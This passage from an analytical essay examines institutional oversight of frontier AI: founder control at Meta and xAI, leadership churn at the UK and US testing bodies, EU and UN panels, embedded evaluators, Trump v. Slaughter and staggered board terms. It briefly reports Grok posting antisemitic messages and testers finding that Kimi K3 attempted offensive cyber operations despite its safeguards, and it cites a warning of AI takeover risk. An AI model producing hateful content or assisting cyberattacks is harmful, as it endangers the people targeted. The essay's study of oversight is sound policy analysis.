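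Investors' groups want an end date on shares with extra votes, but neither founder's control has one. Zuckerberg is 42 and could plausibly run Meta for another thirty years, which very few chief executives of listed companies can expect. Under the simple model of time horizons, such a founder would have much more reason than a hired manager to care about a distant loss to the company.

Both founders have used this freedom to be patient. Meta's virtual reality division has lost more than $70 billion since the end of 2020. Zuckerberg kept up the spending even though Meta's share price fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, partly because investors disliked it. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of settling Mars, which may not happen in his lifetime.

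Their decisions about harm to outsiders are more mixed. According to a lawsuit by Massachusetts, Zuckerberg overruled staff in 2020 who wanted to keep a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery because they feared the filters would harm teenage girls. He said people wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Meta says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. In 2025 Meta published a framework that commits it to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a catastrophic risk, but nobody inside the company could hold Zuckerberg to that promise.

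Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and he registered xAI the same month. In 2024 he supported a California bill on AI safety that OpenAI opposed. But CNBC later found that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in May of that year. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X, and a day later xAI released a new version, Grok 4. Rivals usually publish a safety report with a new model, but xAI published its report about six weeks after the release.

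These events show that a founder with no fixed term can fear a distant catastrophe and still take fewer precautions today than competitors do. They don't reveal what either man was thinking, and other companies have also rushed out models. Extra votes protect Zuckerberg and Musk from impatient shareholders but not from competition with rival laboratories. Either could hold back a dangerous model for two years or release it tomorrow without asking anyone's permission.

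## Government bodies and outside assessors for frontier AI

No director at Meta or SpaceX can overrule the founder, so a check on a dangerous model there has to come from outside. At the end of 2026, the main public bodies that monitor frontier AI are Britain's AI Security Institute, a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department, the European Union's AI Office with its scientific panel, and a scientific panel at the United Nations. None of their heads has the job security of a Federal Reserve governor.

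| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; a unit of the Cabinet Office | The civil service | Three years expected, not binding |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | None of its own; a unit of a Commerce Department agency | The Commerce Department | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision (2024), with powers from the AI Act | The Commission | None fixed |
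| EU scientific panel | AI Act (2024) | The Commission | Two years, renewable |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution (2025) | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years |

Only the EU can force a company to cooperate. Its AI Act lets the Commission, working through the AI Office, demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through outside experts, and fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Britain and the United States rely on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing.

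In 2024 the Commission made one of its own officials, Lucilla Sioli, the first director of the AI Office. The Commission can move officials between posts, so a director has no guaranteed time in the job. But permanent officials who lose a post keep their careers, so they risk less by annoying their superiors than an outside hire would.

The EU's scientific panel can have up to 60 members, who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it to a model they think poses a serious risk. The Commission decides whether to renew their two-year terms, so members depend for reappointment on the institution that receives their alerts. The UN panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They can publish assessments but can't inspect a company.

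### Seven heads in three years

The British and American bodies test models before and after release, and both have changed leaders often. The table runs to early December 2026 and leaves out anyone who filled in as head of the American centre between February 2025 and April 2026.

| Body | Head | Started | Left | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Oliver Ilott | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months |
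| UK | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Autumn 2025 | August 2026 | Under a year |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | August 2026 | Still serving | About 4 months |
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 | February 2025 | 12 months |
| US | Collin Burns | April 2026 | April 2026 | 4 days |
| US | Chris Fall | April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 months |
| US | Arvind Raman (acting) | July 2026 | Still serving | Over 4 months |

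The three people who have left the American post served five months on average, compared with 21 months for the heads of the American nuclear cleanup programme. Three is a small sample, and one of them left after a change of president.

The Commerce Department set up the centre within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction, according to NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST (2025)). Its name changed again in the autumn of 2026.

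Accounts of Burns's removal differ. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the department changed its mind while he was still being onboarded. According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, resigned on 20 July, and a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men, and asked Lutnick to explain. The reasons matter because removing someone over a past employer would discourage other industry experts from applying, whereas a temporary appointment is ordinary administration.

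Raman also runs all of NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

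A body that can't issue orders influences companies mainly by publishing its findings. In July the American centre and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna quoted that finding in his August letter, which he could do only because the two bodies had published it. An unpublished report could still inform officials, but nobody outside government could use it to press them.

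The British institute has also changed its leaders, name and parent department, but seems to have suffered less. Its founding director, Ilott, moved up to a post whose duties included overseeing the institute (official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). His successor, Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and has gone back there (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The current director, de Zoete, advised the prime minister when the government set up the institute. All three had worked in government before taking the post. A chief research officer, who is the director's equal, leads the science.

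In its advertisement for a director, *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute asked candidates to agree to stay at least three years, but said this was "an expectation only" and bound neither side. GAO acknowledged that the fixed term it proposed for the head of the American nuclear cleanup office would not be binding either, although that term would have been set in law.

The institute could also lose its parent department without a vote in Parliament. On 22 July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The department had existed for just over three years, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*. The think tank Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus.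 But the move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister, who had just put AI strategy at the centre of government. A later prime minister could reverse that just as quickly, and the cases of Israel and Hungary show that a legal basis doesn't always save an office either.

### A White House task force and a bill in Congress

In October 2026 President Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier AI developers. One of the four, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). ABC News reported that the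 administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

The president can replace the four or dissolve the force whenever he likes, and his successor will have no duty to keep it. An industry organisation might last longer, since companies could keep paying for it under any president. But if the companies also chose its leaders, the people judging whether a model was safe to release would owe their jobs to the developers.

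Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the American centre in law. If the bill became law, only Congress could abolish the centre, although a president could still leave it without a director and Congress could still cut its budget.

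A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) also provides for a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department or move to another of the department's agencies. The study would recommend what extra powers and funding the centre should have. Under either option, the director would still answer to the Commerce Secretary. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

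### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic is one of two companies that have let outside testers work on their premises or systems. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

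In November OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

This weakens the kind of control over information that protected DuPont. An evaluator who can read internal documents and question staff is much harder to mislead than one who has a week to test a finished model.

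Outside evaluators of frontier AI have less secure access than bank examiners. National banks in the United States must by law admit federal examiners and can lose their charters if they refuse. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to host the evaluator METR, so its access lasts only as long as each company is willing to continue the agreement. METR now works inside both companies, and a quarrel with one could make the other more wary. METR has some protection because a company that ended an agreement just after a critical report would look bad. That protection depends on people noticing, and it would be weakest if the company could point to another reason, such as a leak.

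Evaluators also can't stop a release, so they are most useful when a body that can, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, reads their findings.

### Trump v. Slaughter

American lawmakers who want a stronger public body now face a Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. The Court issued it on 29 June 2026, the same day as its decision on Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and a 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

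The protection had survived an earlier challenge. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of the listed reasons, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC did not use the president's executive power because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Congress relied on this ruling for ninety years when it created agencies whose members a president could not freely dismiss.

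In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf.

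Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argued that the Constitution does not address removal, that early American opinion on the question was divided, and that it made no sense to let Congress protect only the officials who set interest rates from removal. The majority answered that the Federal Reserve follows a distinct tradition going back to the country's first national banks. A new AI agency would have no such history to justify an exemption.

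The ruling gave clear examples of executive power but not a complete definition. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three: making rules that bind private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them in federal court on the government's behalf. The president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

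### What Congress can still give a new agency

After *Slaughter*, the more power an AI oversight body has over companies, the less protection its members can have.

| What the body does | Can Congress protect its members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Licenses models, writes binding rules, fines companies or sues them | Almost certainly not |
| Tests models that companies volunteer, and publishes the results | Possibly |
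| Investigates and reports for Congress, outside the executive branch | Yes, but it can't enforce anything |

The middle row depends on a narrow possibility the Court left open, that an agency with no executive power at all may fall outside the rule. A body that only tested models and published the results might qualify. One that could force a company to hand over its model probably would not, because the Court counted the FTC's power to investigate businesses among the functions that made it executive.

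For the last row, Congress could create an AI auditor modelled on GAO, the audit office that studied the nuclear cleanup programme. GAO's head serves a single fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so an AI auditor of this kind could tell lawmakers that a model was dangerous but could not block it.

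Congress could also protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency, from dismissal. The Court did not say whether the president can directly dismiss them, so a law might let the president dismiss the agency's head freely while protecting its chief scientist. Courts may well strike that down too, because the reasoning in *Slaughter* casts doubt on the older cases that allowed such protection.

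The Congressional Research Service points to other tools that do not depend on removal. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can prescribe procedures that an agency must follow before acting, and the Court has never questioned such general rules. Congress can also require a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose a seven-member board has four members from the president's party and needs five votes to approve the release of a dangerous kind of model. If the president dismisses the other three, the remaining four still can't approve a release until the Senate confirms a fifth member.

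That works only if a model needs approval before release. If the board instead needed five votes to stop a release, dismissing three members would leave it unable to stop any. Unfilled seats cause the same problem. The defence nuclear safety board lacks a quorum, but the plants it oversees keep running. If approval were required, however, a Senate that never got round to confirming members would also hold up harmless models and useful medical tools.

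A fixed term is still lawful, but it could not prevent a dismissal. Congress therefore has to decide how much power to give an agency that the president will control, and it may find that decision hard to undo. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto any law that took power away from such an agency, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

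### Pay and fresh knowledge

The British institute advertised its directorship at £100,000 to £162,500 a year, which is high for a civil servant but low for the industry. At Anthropic's listing price, an employee's 10,000 shares were worth $830,000, or about four years' pay at the top of that range. The American centre's whole budget would cover about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, while the British institute has about 200 staff.

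Governments can still recruit people who care about the work or want experience they could not get elsewhere. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and later also became the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). But each of these recruits could earn several times as much by returning to industry.

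Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who finished a seven-year term in December 2026 would have taken office in December 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. A member finishing a fourteen-year term that month would have started in 2012, when the best-known AI systems recognised objects in photographs. Limbach and colleagues found that chief executives reached their peak sooner in fast-moving industries, and few industries move as fast as this one. Test results go out of date even faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about three months after the British and American testers reported on Kimi K3.

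Members can keep learning, and some of what they need to know, such as how companies behave under pressure, changes slowly. But overseers also need current technical knowledge, and most of it is inside the companies. The government can hire people who have just left them, as Britain did with Leung, or rule such people out, as the White House reportedly did with Burns. Hiring them brings in people with friends, and sometimes shares, at the companies they will judge, while ruling them out leaves the overseer dependent on what the companies choose to explain.

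### Later jobs in the industry

Several people who checked AI companies have since gone to work for one. Kelly, the first head of the American institute, later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's trust to its management. Christiano went from Anthropic's trust to the American institute, as its head of AI safety, and then to the OpenAI Foundation's board. This board seat is also an oversight role, so his move isn't simply a case of an official profiting from his government job.

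Studies of other regulators give mixed evidence on whether the hope of such a job makes officials lenient. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that lawyers at the SEC, the American stock market regulator, had generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined law firms that defend companies against it, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. The exception was lawyers who left for firms in Washington. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners approved more applications from the law firms that later hired them.

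One plausible explanation is that winning a tough case in public advertises a lawyer's skill, while an examiner who quietly approves an application does a favour that hardly anyone else notices. Published model evaluations are more like the court cases, because a tester who finds a serious flaw becomes known for it. If so, the American centre's decision to stop publishing also removes a reason for ambitious staff to be strict.

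Cooling-off rules limit what former officials can do for a period after leaving. American law permanently bars them from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter they handled, and bars senior officials for one year from lobbying their old agency on anyone else's behalf. Neither rule stops them from taking the new job. In Britain, senior officials must get approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave, but the rules have no legal force, and officials who ignore them risk little beyond embarrassment. EU officials must report new jobs for two years, and their former institution can forbid ones that conflict with its interests.

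A stricter rule would forbid overseers from working for any frontier AI company for some years after leaving office. Suppose an official earns $200,000 and could earn $1 million at a company. A two-year ban would cost that person $1.6 million if he or she spent it in public or academic work. The ban would greatly weaken the official's motive to please a future employer, but many good candidates would refuse the post. It would also be harsher in AI than in slower-moving fields, because two years away from the latest models would make the official's knowledge much less valuable. A government could pay people during the ban, as some banks do when staff leave for a rival, but paying two departing officials $1 million a year each would use up a fifth of the American centre's annual budget.

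### The arithmetic of staggered terms

If nobody leaves early, the number of seats that a president fills on a board with staggered terms is simple to work out:

seats filled = years in office × (number of seats ÷ length of term)

| Board | A seat comes free every | Seats filled in four years | New president's appointees become a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, five-year terms | Year | 4 of 5 | In the third year |
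| Seven seats, seven-year terms | Year | 4 of 7 | In the fourth year |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms | Two years | 2 of 7 | In the eighth year, if re-elected |

The Federal Reserve's board has the structure in the last row. The first two rows differ less than they seem to, because a seat comes free every year in both, and whoever fills the seats needs only one more appointment for a majority on the larger board.

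Early departures speed up turnover. If members of a seven-seat board with fourteen-year terms stay for seven years on average, a seat opens about once a year instead of once every two years. At some agencies, custom encourages members to leave early. When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, he named a new chair on his first day, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he dismissed the other two Democrats, leaving only Republicans. Staggered seven-year terms had delayed a complete change of control by about two months.

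Staggered terms also don't spread out a new board's first appointments. Every seat starts empty, so the president who signs the law appoints all the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and gives some of them short first terms to start the rotation.

### Terms and the pace of AI

Some researchers expect the main danger soon. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). Suppose, optimistically, that Congress creates an AI board in early 2027 and its members take office in mid-2027. The table shows how many seats the president who takes office in January 2029 would have filled by two later dates if that president served eight years and no member left early.

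| Board | By November 2029 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Five seats, five-year terms | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Seven seats, seven-year terms | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

If the danger arrives by late 2029, the three designs give almost the same result. President Trump would have appointed nearly everyone on the board under any of them, so the choice of the first members would matter far more than the length of their terms. Even 2027 may be too soon to expect a working board, since the American centre has gone more than four months without a permanent director, even though appointing one doesn't need the Senate's approval. If the danger comes in the late 2030s, long staggered terms would make a substantial difference, though many of the first members would have outdated technical knowledge by then.

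Tenures at existing bodies are no better matched to a danger three years away. De Zoete will still be running the British institute in the summer of 2029 only if he stays for his full expected three years. The UN panel's first members will finish their terms that year. By that summer, members of the EU panel will have needed at least one renewal to remain, and each of Anthropic's trustees will have faced renewal three times.

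Any American board with power to stop a release would also be subject to *Slaughter*. The president who takes office in January 2029 could dismiss all its members on the first day, whether they had one year left to serve or thirteen.
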